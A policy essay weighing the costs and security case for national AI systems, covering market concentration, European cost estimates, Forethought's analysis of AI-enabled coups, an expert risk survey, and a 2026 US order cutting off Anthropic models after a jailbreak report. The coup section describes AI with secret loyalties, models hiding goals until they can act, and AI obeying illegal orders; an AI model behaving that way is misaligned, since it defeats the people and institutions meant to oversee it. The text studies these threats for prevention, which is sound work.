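If Anthropic doubled its prices, many customers would move to OpenAI or Google. Competition among even a few companies therefore limits what each can charge. It protects customers much less if all the companies withdraw at once, for example because the US government orders American companies to stop serving a country. Customers can also suffer if a single company drops them and its competitors have no spare chips to serve them.

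Akimitsu makes a related distinction between price rises and loss of supply for inputs further up the supply chain. A small rise in an input's price raises the cost of the finished product in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If a mineral makes up 1% of the cost of a chip and its price triples, the chip costs 2% more. If the mineral is unavailable and has no substitute, nobody can make the chip. Akimitsu concludes that the danger with such minerals is losing them altogether. The argument applies only partly to compute. Because compute is the largest input to a foundation model, developers also have reason to worry about its price.

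Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) give a more general account of this power in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*. In their model, a dominant country demands concessions by threatening to cut others off from something they need. Its power depends on how much worse off a target would be without access. Anything that improves the shared system, including economies of scale, can increase that loss by leaving the alternatives small and poor.

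The power to deny access rises steeply as a supplier approaches full control. A standard formula illustrates this. If suppliers with a share s of a buyer's spending withdraw, the cost of getting the same service from the others is multiplied by:

(1 − s)^(−1/(ε − 1))

Here ε measures how easily the buyer can substitute one supplier for another. With a hypothetical ε of 5, losing suppliers with a 95% share raises the buyer's cost by 111%. At 85% the rise is 61%, and at 75% it is 41%. The first ten-point drop in share therefore reduces the cost increase by more than twice as much as the next. The formula assumes that the remaining suppliers can expand at the same cost, which AI clouds cannot do at short notice.

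Clayton and colleagues conclude that a country can gain a good deal of security from a modest alternative to a shared system. But when every government builds its own, each ignores the harm that its departure does to those who still use the shared system. In the simplest version of their model, all countries other than the one that can coerce them cut themselves off completely, although each would have been better off with neither coercion nor defences against it. Clayton and colleagues apply the model to financial services such as payment systems, which become more useful as more people join. This effect is weaker for AI models, but their users do share fixed costs.

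### What separate national markets would cost

The earlier formula shows what happens to those shared costs when demand is split. Suppose the world has a billion users, divided equally among ten countries, and serving each user still costs $100 a year. The last column shows the result if developing models costs $40 billion a year instead of $4 billion.

| Hypothetical arrangement | Users per provider | Average cost per user, $4 billion a year | Average cost per user, $40 billion a year |
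|---|---|---|---|
| One global provider | 1 billion | $104 | $140 |
| Five global providers | 200 million | $120 | $300 |
| Ten national monopolies | 100 million | $140 | $500 |
| One smaller country on its own | 5 million | $900 | $8,100 |

Moving from five global providers to ten national ones raises the average cost by 17% in the cheaper case and 67% in the more expensive one. Large countries might accept that. Even in the cheaper case, the smaller country would pay 7.5 times as much as it would under five global providers. It could save most of that money by adapting an open-weight model. If the adaptation cost $50 million a year, the country's average cost would be $110 per user, but it would depend on someone else to keep releasing good models.

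Planned spending by the largest companies shows how far most governments are from the more expensive case. After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon planned a combined $725 billion in capital spending for 2026 (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, Tom's Hardware, 2026). Amazon has since raised its plan to about $220 billion (*Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*, Fortune, 2026) and Alphabet to between $195 billion and $205 billion (*Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again*, SiliconANGLE, 2026), so the total is now above $725 billion.

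By comparison, Korinek and Vipra list more than $50 billion for semiconductors under the American CHIPS and Science Act, €43 billion under the European Chips Act and $47.5 billion for China's latest state-backed chip fund. Together, these multi-year programmes come to about a fifth of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026 alone. But a country would not have to match the companies' budgets to serve its own users, because those budgets pay for services around the world and for some things unrelated to AI.

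The most widely quoted estimate of the cost of European cloud and AI is close to $600 billion over ten years. GZERO Media credits it to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) and compares it to about 30% of the EU's budget over the same period. The number comes from CEPA's *Digital Sovereignty*, an opinion essay by Nicklas Lundblad, who previously led public policy work at Google DeepMind. Lundblad argues for partnerships rather than technological self-sufficiency. His estimate is €500 billion ($582 billion) for cloud and AI, and €3.6 trillion for replacing American technology more broadly.

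Lundblad calls his method a Fermi approximation, a rough calculation from round numbers, and says the costs could vary by 40% either way, so cloud and AI could cost between €300 billion and €700 billion. He first describes the €3.6 trillion total as the minimum needed to match American technology companies, but in the appendix he aims for only about 20% of critical technology markets. Nearly half of the total is an assumed loss of 1% of GDP a year while Europe catches up. Lundblad says he discounts this loss at 3% a year, which would give about €1.45 trillion, but the €1.7 trillion he reports is undiscounted.

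Lundblad's cloud and AI estimate is also out of date. He compared it with the roughly €150 billion ($175 billion at his exchange rate) that five American companies were spending each year. Four companies now plan to spend more than four times as much, and scaling his estimate in proportion would raise it above $2 trillion. Even without scaling, those four companies would spend as much in less than ten months as he estimated for Europe over ten years.

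Other estimates differ in what they cover. Supporters of EuroStack, a plan for European technology at every layer, proposed €300 billion in an article for CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank. A draft from the European Commission put the need for cloud, AI and semiconductors at €320 billion over ten years, according to Agence Europe's *EUR320 billion needed over 10 years to strengthen EU's autonomy in cloud*. The Belfer Center (2026) puts the cost of the Commission's aim of at least tripling data-centre capacity at about €300 billion by 2036. ECIPE's *The EU's Trillion Dollar Gap in ICT and Cloud Computing Capacities* estimates that catching up with American investment would take between $157 billion and $1.2 trillion a year. The amount a country needs depends mostly on whether it wants a usable alternative or parity with the United States.

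Public money would cover only part of any of these sums. CERRE's *Can the EU reconcile digital sovereignty and economic competitiveness?* (2025) notes that the Commission's proposed Competitiveness Fund would give about €55 billion to digital leadership. RUSI's *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty* expects one part of the EU's plans to need about €200 billion of investment, most of it private. Private investors will want customers, and there may be too few if the European service costs more and works less well.

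### Security as a reason to pay more

Cost comparisons leave out the main reason many governments give for national systems. According to CER (2026), the Centre for European Reform's analysis of the EU's plans, the proposed limits on foreign cloud companies are based on the risk of a "kill switch" or foreign snooping. By that reasoning, a European cloud can be worth having even if it always costs more than an American one and neither threat materializes.

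Suppose a European alternative costs an extra €50 billion a year, and losing American services would cost Europe a tenth of its €17 trillion annual output, or €1.7 trillion. If the alternative prevented the whole loss, it would pay for itself if the yearly chance of a cut-off were above 2.9%. If it prevented only half, the chance would have to be above 5.9%. A European cloud that could not get replacement chips might prevent less than half. Nobody knows the probability of a cut-off, and building an alternative could lower it by making a cut-off less useful as a threat.

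## Threat analyses and expert ratings of concentrated power

Some researchers worry less about a supplier cutting off its customers than about what the people who control very capable AI could do to their own country, such as taking over its government or making sure nobody can remove them from office. The most detailed account is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It is a threat analysis, a study of how something unprecedented could happen and how it might be prevented.

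Forethought assumes future AI that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, hacking, planning strategy and persuading people, and that can run robots in place of soldiers. It reports that many researchers and industry leaders find this plausible within five or ten years, but that experts disagree widely. The rest of its argument depends on this assumption. Hadshar told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that she wouldn't be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI stayed at its current level.

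### Loyal workforces, secret loyalties and exclusive access

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them may refuse an order. AI could remove this check if it replaced them with systems that obey one person. Forethought gives the example of an army that buys robots to replace soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power, when nobody need be planning a coup. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots follow presidential orders. The developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority. The head of state later gives an illegal order, and the robots carry it out.

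Careful drafting would not entirely solve this problem. In a constitutional crisis, the authorities disagree about what the law requires, and an AI system may not know enough to judge. A system that refuses too readily would also be less useful, so its buyers would have a reason to loosen the rules.

AI could also have a secret loyalty, working for one person while appearing to serve the institution that uses it. Forethought thinks executives of AI companies are the people most likely to arrange this. A chief executive whose AI systems do the company's research could tell them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation. That generation would pass it on to its successors, and an army might eventually buy one of them. Researchers have already trained models that hide their goals until they can act on them. But Forethought considers deception by today's models basic and easy to discover,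 and thinks it would be very difficult for someone to corrupt a prominent model now without their colleagues noticing. The danger would grow if AI replaced those colleagues, or if outside auditors had much weaker AI than the company they were checking.

The third risk is exclusive access, where a few people can use capabilities that nobody else has. They might hack into an army's autonomous weapons or secretly build their own. They might also use superior legal and political advice to win elections and dismantle the limits on their power without force. Someone attempting a coup would not need to control the whole army. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and a few battalions have sometimes been enough when other units stayed out of it. However, those cases are weak evidence about rich democracies, where coups almost never happen.

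### Concentration among projects and inside them

Forethought distinguishes having few leading AI projects from having few people in control of each one. The number of projects could fall because of the rising costs and feedback loops described earlier, or because a government merges its country's developers. A commission of the US Congress has already called for an AI version of the Manhattan Project.

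Control within a project could also pass to fewer people. Many employees of AI companies can now use internal models with few safeguards, and the public gets a more restricted version some months later. Forethought expects companies to limit access further as models become more dangerous. Once AI does most of the research, fewer employees will need access for their work. Executives could exempt themselves from the restrictions, and senior officials could demand access on national security grounds.

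National AI systems mainly affect the number of projects. Suppose three leading developers in one country become ten in ten countries, but only the head of government and a few officials in each country can use its best model. Every citizen still faces a small group with far better AI than anyone else in the country. Counts of chip ownership, and any Herfindahl-Hirschman index based on them, would not show this because they do not measure how many people inside each owner can give orders.

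New projects also need sufficiently capable models to counter concentrated power. A country can serve most of its users with a model six months behind the best, but that model may do little against someone with exclusive access to the best one. Forethought argues that once AI speeds up its own development, a lag of months could become an enormous gap in capability. A national system running last year's open-weight model would protect its users from losing service but do little to restrain a leading laboratory.

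Researchers at a national project close to the frontier could examine another developer's models for hidden loyalties, which may be impossible when one project is far ahead of everyone else. Forethought therefore recommends supporting frontier development and the compute supply chain in several countries. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* similarly suggests building data centres in democracies other than the United States. Any run by an American company would still be subject to American jurisdiction.

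National systems could also protect armies and ministries from AI models secretly loyal to a foreign company or state. A government that trains its own model can inspect the data and code at every step, but one that adapts a foreign model may inherit whatever the original developer built into it, even if the model runs on chips in a state-owned building.

### How power could shift without a coup

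80,000 Hours describes a slower route in which existing institutions survive but lose much of their influence. Governments now have a financial interest in healthy, educated citizens, because they work and pay taxes. Workers can also strike. If AI did most of the work, strikes would do little harm, and a government could fund itself with revenue from AI companies.

Hadshar compares this with the "resource curse", the tendency of some states that depend on oil or minerals to neglect or exploit their people. Norway, an oil-rich democracy, is a counterexample. It may have escaped because its institutions were already strong when the oil money arrived, or because it depends less on oil. By Hadshar's rough figures, oil provides about 30% of Norway's public revenue, compared with about 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. Three approximate figures can't show which explanation is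 right, but if the share of revenue is what matters, Norway's example is less reassuring, because Hadshar expects AI eventually to provide nearly all public revenue.

Elections could continue while power becomes concentrated. In Hadshar's example, political parties use biased AI from large technology companies to help choose their candidates. Voters without jobs pick whoever offers the most generous payments, while a small group decides foreign policy and investment. A leader could also enforce the law selectively. Forethought notes that governments have many legal powers they rarely use because they lack staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could investigate every opponent for minor offences and leave supporters alone.

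There are good reasons to doubt that democracy would erode so easily. Retired and unemployed people can vote even though they produce little, so political rights don't depend only on economic value. Hadshar accepts this, but points out that most people do not live in democracies and that AI could change beliefs about who deserves a vote. She also thinks there may be an intermediate period in which manual workers become more valuable because AI has replaced office work first. They could use that leverage to strengthen institutions before they lose it.

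The resource curse is a slower route to concentrated power than a coup, and it has different implications for national AI systems. A national system that loses money, as many probably would at the costs estimated for separate national markets, makes a government more dependent on its taxpayers. The danger is greater for a state that owns or taxes very profitable AI companies. At present that mainly means the United States, though a successful state-owned developer could create the same problem elsewhere.

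Workers in countries without an AI industry could lose income while the profits go abroad, and 80,000 Hours quotes Hadshar's view that rich countries share very little of their wealth with poor ones. If a national AI system kept some of those profits at home, that would be a benefit that comparisons of cost per user leave out.

Control over information is harder to assess, and 80,000 Hours calls it the least studied part of the problem. People may come to rely on AI assistants to tell them what is happening in the world, and an assistant can favour its owner's interests even if nobody intended it to. That owner is a company abroad if the assistant is foreign, or the government that citizens are trying to judge if it is state-run. Journalists and courts would be especially exposed if they had to use the state-run assistant.

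### The relocation argument

Forethought names the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. A national system can take power away from foreign executives and give it to a domestic head of state. The argument that this only relocates the danger has four premises:

1. A national system gives the government more control over the AI that its ministries, police and army use.
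2. A leader can use that control to make the AI loyal to one person instead of to the law.
3. The AI replaces officials and soldiers who might have refused an illegal order.
4. Foreign suppliers would have restrained the leader more than domestic ones do.

If all four are true, a national system makes a domestic takeover more likely even as it reduces foreign leverage.

How much control the government gains depends on who runs the system, and public funding alone doesn't give a leader access to the training process. A president who appoints the head of a state laboratory may be able to change how it trains its models. A ministry that rents computing power from a private company, as French customers of Thales's cloud do, has much less say in how models are trained.

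A leader could also obtain loyal AI without a national system. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president fills the executive branch with AI that puts presidential directives first and makes only minimal legal checks. Officials resign in protest, but the courts allow the plan to go ahead. Hadshar says something similar could happen with several competing private suppliers if democratic institutions were already weakening and the companies failed to coordinate a refusal. The relocation argument therefore needs evidence that a national system makes such a takeover easier, not just that a takeover is possible.

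Replacing people who might refuse orders requires much better AI and a government willing to rely on it. Armies usually adopt new technology slowly, but Hadshar thinks this offers less protection than it seems to, because an army that has bought little AI will have little practice in vetting it when a crisis forces it to hurry. The risk of a coup comes from later uses of a national system, particularly in the army, the police and bodies that run elections, rather than from using it to answer tax questions or translate documents.

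The premise about foreign suppliers is the least certain. Forethought sees contracts as a useful restraint because a government cannot change a supplier's terms of service on its own. It could change them much more easily if it owned the supplier. But a foreign company might keep serving an abusive government for the money, or because its own government wanted to help an ally. Past cut-offs give some evidence of when suppliers refuse service, but they happened in different circumstances.

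Suppose ten countries of equal size depend on one AI project, and there is a 2% chance that a small group uses it to take over all ten. If each country instead has its own project with an independent 2% risk, the chance that at least one country is taken over rises to 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰), but the chance that all ten are is close to zero. In both cases, an average of 2% of people end up under such a regime. If state control doubles the risk in each country, that average rises to 4%.

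Separate systems can therefore make takeovers more frequent and still be worthwhile, because each takeover affects fewer people and may be easier to reverse. Hadshar notes that Nazi Germany lost to rival powers and that the Soviet Union fell behind its competitors. A regime that controlled the whole world would have no rivals. Forethought also worries about this outcome, since a coup in the country that leads in AI could give its organisers power over all the others. The example assumes that the risks are independent, but ten systems built on the same model could share the same hidden loyalty.

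### Courts, legislatures and several suppliers

The main reply to the relocation argument is that a country can restrain its own government. Forethought proposes that no single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup. Large operations could need approval from several officers, and a court could veto unlawful orders. Legislators from all major parties would know what the most powerful systems could do and have access to many of the same tools as the executive. If a government created a central project, Forethought would prefer a partnership with private companies to nationalisation, and would let several organisations sell access to the resulting models.

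National systems have an advantage here. A parliament can require a domestic laboratory to open its training data and code to inspectors, but it may have no practical way to compel a laboratory in California. Citizens can also vote out a government that misuses a national system, at least while elections still work, whereas they have no vote on the management of a foreign supplier.

Several domestic suppliers help only if they are independent. Forethought warns that ten makers of military equipment would offer little protection if all of them used AI from the same project, because that project could corrupt all ten products. The same applies to national companies that all adapt one open-weight model. They may compete on price and service but share the original model's flaws.

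Independent suppliers are also expensive. In the earlier hypothetical example, a country with five million users and one national developer paid $900 per user each year. With two developers, each spending $4 billion a year on models and serving half the users, the average would be $1,700. Large countries and groups of countries can afford this protection more easily than small ones.

These checks also depend on a functioning democracy, and Forethought limits its recommendations to democratic countries. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which both have ambitious national AI plans, have no elected legislature that could remove the ruler. The relocation argument is strongest for a state-run, single-supplier system in such a country, and much weaker for a privately run system in a democracy with independent courts.

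Measures against one kind of takeover can make another easier. Government supervision of AI companies makes it harder for an executive to seize power, but it gives officials more influence over the companies. Hadshar imagines a well-meaning company that hides a way to disable its systems in case a government tries to use them for a coup. A thorough audit for secret loyalties would remove this safeguard along with any malicious mechanisms. She sees no robust answer to whether people should trust companies or governments more.

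Concentration may also have benefits. According to 80,000 Hours, a sole developer would face less pressure to neglect safety, and fewer people would have access to capabilities that could help make biological weapons. But the struggle to become that sole developer could lead powerful people to take greater risks. 80,000 Hours considers it unclear whether concentration would reduce or increase other dangers from AI overall.

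### Expert ratings of the risk

Scenarios show how a takeover could happen, but not how likely it is. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) put that question to 272 experts from 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

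The experts considered 24 risks over the following five years and rated the severity of only those they knew about. For each risk they rated, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that companies and governments add no new protections, and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risk. One of the risks was power centralisation, which the study defines as AI concentrating power and resources among those who own or have access to powerful systems. Another was competitive dynamics, in which developers or states race to deploy AI and release unsafe systems.

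| Average expert rating | Power centralisation | Competitive dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Severity from 1 to 5, no new protections | 3.47 | 3.49 |
| Probability of catastrophe, no new protections | 18.0% | 16.6% |
| 95% interval for that probability | 12.1–24.8% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Probability of catastrophe, pragmatic protections | 11% | 7% |

Both risks were among the five with the highest average severity. Averages within that group ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49, so the exact order means little. In a separate question, all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most. Power centralisation came second, chosen by 23.5%, behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. This is good evidence that concern about concentrated power extends well beyond Forethought and 80,000 Hours.

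The 18% figure covers more than coups. The study's definition of power centralisation includes unequal distribution of benefits, and an outcome counted as a catastrophe if it caused more than $100 billion in losses, more than a million deaths, or the global collapse of democracy. The experts could therefore have had different outcomes in mind, such as dictatorship or lost wages.

The response format may also have raised the probabilities. Someone with no idea how to answer could spread the points evenly and put 20% on catastrophe. The experts did lean towards more serious harm, because their average severity was above the 3.0 that an even spread would give. But they gave all 24 risks at least a 5% probability of catastrophe even with pragmatic protections, which suggests that they were reluctant to give very low numbers.

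Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts specialise in AI risks and have no record as forecasters. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best forecasters do. People who volunteer for such a survey may also be more worried than their colleagues, and 79% of the experts came from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues describe their estimates as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, but this is a loose check, since both 1.8% and 18% would pass it. The 95% intervals reflect variation among the experts, not the chance that all of them are wrong.

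The wording of a survey question can change experts' answers a great deal. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could automate all human tasks by 2047, but the date was 2116 when the question was about all human occupations.

The Delphi study also provides little guidance on national AI systems. It did not define "pragmatic" protections, so each expert could imagine different policies, and it did not cover which ones would work. A new national project might reduce the concentration of power but add another competitor to a race. The survey's ratings for these two risks are nearly equal, so a government can't use them to tell whether the trade-off is worthwhile.

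The experts gave the most responsibility for dealing with nearly all the risks to general-purpose AI developers and "governance actors", a single category that included governments, regulators and standards bodies. The relocation argument depends on separating these bodies, because a ministry that runs an AI system and a regulator that restrains it have different interests. The experts gave relatively little responsibility to companies that supply computing power or data, and considered them among the least vulnerable.

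### What large companies disclose

Almost none of the 200 large companies studied in *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) acknowledged power centralisation or competitive dynamics as an AI risk. The study examined public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and another 100 chosen at random from the next 900. A language model found and classified statements about the same 24 risks, and people checked the results. About a third of the largest 100 acknowledged no AI risk at all, as did an estimated 62% of the largest 1,000.

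Companies were much more likely to mention familiar problems such as discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend.

In annual reports, companies mainly tell investors what could hurt the company. A cloud provider that gains power from AI has little reason to list this as a threat to its own business. Saeri and colleagues also note that a company may manage a risk without disclosing it, or disclose it and do nothing. Annual reports therefore don't show that executives have considered the danger of concentrated power and dismissed it.

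The sample also leaves out several developers of the most capable models because those companies are not publicly traded. Still, the study shows that investors and regulators cannot rely on voluntary reports to learn how large companies see this risk. A national system run directly by a ministry has no shareholders and would not appear in such a sample, so they would learn even less about it.

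## Cases in which access to AI or cloud services was cut off

The security argument for national AI systems rests on the fear that a foreign supplier or its government will cut off access. The most prominent case so far came in June 2026, when the US government barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* that, by several accounts, this was the first export control on specific AI models rather than chips.

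### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the general public and had much stronger safeguards, including smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that block requests resembling cyberattacks. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected organisations that use it to find and repair software flaws. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* (2026) reports that there are about 50 of them.

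Three days later, at 5:21pm Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals from both models, in the United States or abroad, including those on Anthropic's own staff. The ban was formally a licence requirement. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) explains that foreigners needed a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, to use the models.

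The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening, including Americans. Its other models, such as Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, stayed available, according to Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*.

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Officials feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" Fable 5 by wording requests to get past its safeguards. Early coverage connected the order to a jailbreak posted on X on 10 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* relays reports that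 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials. According to S&P Global, a member of Congress asked Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, about a report on Jassy's role, and Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it. Amazon both invests in Anthropic and competes with it.

Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the reasons for it. In its tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the freely available Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration code. A company's tests of its own product during a dispute with a regulator are weak evidence, but more than 80 cybersecurity leaders, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter making a similar argument. They considered Anthropic's models only an incremental advance over rival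 systems and warned that the order would hamper people who fix software flaws.

Anthropic also objected on principle. It accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants this done under a statute and through a transparent, fair process. It argued that if regulators recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, developers could release almost nothing new. Export specialists told Reuters that the legal basis was also doubtful, because customers use such models remotely and nobody ships anything abroad. Anthropic and the government negotiated a settlement, which left the legal question open.

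Outside observers disagreed about who was to blame. Fortune (2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, who couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Others blamed Anthropic for presenting the first Mythos model as too dangerous for general release. Advertising a product as dangerous does make it easier for a government to restrict it.

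### How access returned

The government eased the controls in two stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day, after about two and a half weeks offline. Foreign users of Mythos 5 waited longer. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing it only in September, after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

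Anthropic made several concessions. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. It promised the government early access to important new models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for government research. Some of this extended existing work. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland) describes a letter, seen by Bloomberg, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had also agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. Access was denied for less than three weeks, but the resulting conditions and monitoring have no end date.

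Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticises the administration's "flip-flopping". That access was restored quickly is only partly reassuring for foreign customers, since the same officials could change their minds again just as quickly.

The order was also unusually disruptive for the country that issued it, because American customers lost service along with everyone else. A future order may not have this effect. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to evaluate whether they need internal controls on the nationality of AI users. A developer with such controls could cut off foreigners and keep serving Americans. In the first stage of restoring access, only American organisations got Mythos 5 back.

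### Reactions in Britain, the EU and India

Accounts conflict on whether Britain asked for an exemption. The Telegraph reported that Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the order asking the White House for one, and that a source close to President Trump gave the request "zero chance". But Starmer's spokesman told Politico that Britain had not asked for one, according to vc.ru's *Премьер-министр Великобритании запросил у США доступ к Claude Mythos и Fable*, a Russian summary of the coverage. Chandler (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* that both Britain and the EU lobbied for exemptions. There is no sign that either got one.

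Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, treated the order as a defence problem, because armed forces now use the most capable models in drones and cybersecurity. The Next Web also describes hospitals, financial firms and government researchers losing a tool they had built into their work, but it names none of them. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few organisations can have depended on it much. Losing a model that a hospital had used for two years would be far more serious.

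European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told Euronews that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners (*US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital commissioner, wrote on X that Europe was an economic opportunity, not a security risk, according to News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026). Regnier also called the episode a further illustration of why Europe needs more technological sovereignty.

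ABP Live's *Claude-Maker Anthropic Suspends Mythos 5, Fable 5 Access for Foreign Nationals* reports that Sridhar Vembu, co-founder of the Indian software company Zoho, declared globalisation dead and urged Indian organisations to adopt smaller Indian and Chinese open-source models. The author Anand Raghunathan recalled that the United States had once denied India cryogenic rocket engines, which India then developed itself. The comparison is encouraging but loose, because a rocket engine can remain useful for decades, while a new AI model can fall behind within months.

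### What would have kept working in June

Most people who lost Fable 5 could switch to another model the same evening. The closest was Opus 4.8, which Anthropic already used to answer requests that Fable 5's safeguards blocked. GPT-5.5 was another option. The order left these customers with a slightly older model instead of the best one for two and a half weeks. But both substitutes are also American, and a broader order could have removed them on the same day. Kimi K2.7 was the only substitute in Anthropic's tests from outside the United States.

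Mythos 5 was harder to replace. Anthropic considered it better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so organisations that relied on it to check their own software had no equal alternative. The law firm Mishcon de Reya wrote that no British model competed with either Fable 5 or Mythos 5 and that the gap would not close quickly.

Having the servers in Europe would not have helped, because the order applied to foreign users wherever they were. Anthropic afterwards had to restore Fable 5 on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as on its own service. A locally run cloud may protect its customers from an order addressed to a foreign data-centre operator, but it can't protect them from one addressed to the developer of the model they use.

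A national stack with its own model would have kept running throughout the cutoff, but users would have had only that model's capabilities. European researchers quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* disagree about whether such a stack is worth having. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wants Europe to develop and operate capable models because the United States can switch off its own at any time. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that Europe could build anything like Mythos or Fable 5, and would rather secure access through contracts and trade policy. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen says the French developer Mistral has "fallen far behind".

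As with the cost estimates, much depends on whether a country wants a usable alternative or one that matches the most advanced models. Following Vembu's advice would have kept hospitals and ministries running in June, but it would not have replaced what Mythos 5 offered to defenders. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen also warns that nobody should count on companies to keep releasing open-weight models. A country could still use a copy it had already downloaded, but that copy would fall behind newer models.

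### Chip controls and the diffusion rule

Controls on chips act more slowly than controls on models, because buyers can keep using the chips they already own. This gives them time to look for alternatives, but they can't expand or replace their hardware as planned. Since October 2022, the United States has required licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies have turned to domestic chips, smuggled chips and data centres abroad.

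China also comes closest to a test of a national stack under pressure, because it has its own suppliers at almost every layer. Its developers have kept releasing models, some of which are popular around the world. Yet China received only about 10% of the AI compute supplied since 2022, according to the trade-based estimate described earlier. The controls can't account for the whole shortfall, because American companies have also invested far more than Chinese ones. Still, the Chinese stack kept working, but it did not make up for the lost imports.

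In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to extend chip controls to most of the world. Frazier (2025) explains in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* that the administration's "diffusion rule" divided countries into three tiers. Eighteen countries, including Britain, France and Germany, would have had more or less unrestricted access to American chips. Most others would have faced a cap on purchases, and about 25 adversaries already under American arms embargoes an effective ban. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

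No country lost chips because of the caps, but the plan itself did some damage to trust in the United States. Frazier saw the rule as the moment when the United States stopped being a reliable part of other countries' AI stacks. CNAS's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) found that by February 2026 many governments were hedging against the chance that Washington would change the rules or use their dependence as leverage. Hedging by building domestic data centres would have helped little under the caps. A country that filled them with Nvidia chips would have reached its limit sooner, while one that rented computing power in Britain or Germany could probably have avoided the caps.

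### Sanctions and office software

Two cases from 2025 concern email and office software rather than AI, but the same companies supply AI services, and the same legal mechanism could cut off access to those too. In February, the Trump administration imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled his email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft denied having suspended its services to the court.

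These two accounts don't quite contradict each other, because a supplier can disconnect one official and still serve the institution. Microsoft did not dispute that Khan had lost his account, but whether Microsoft or the court made the decision remains contested. Proton kept working because it is outside American jurisdiction, and running its own mail server would also have protected the court from being cut off by Microsoft. But sanctions also deter banks and other foreign companies that do business in the United States from dealing with the people sanctioned, so a European provider might have dropped Khan of its own accord.

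In July 2025, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, days after the EU sanctioned the refiner. Nayara said it had paid for its licences and received no notice. It switched to an Indian email provider and sued in the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the services within about eight days, before the court ruled.

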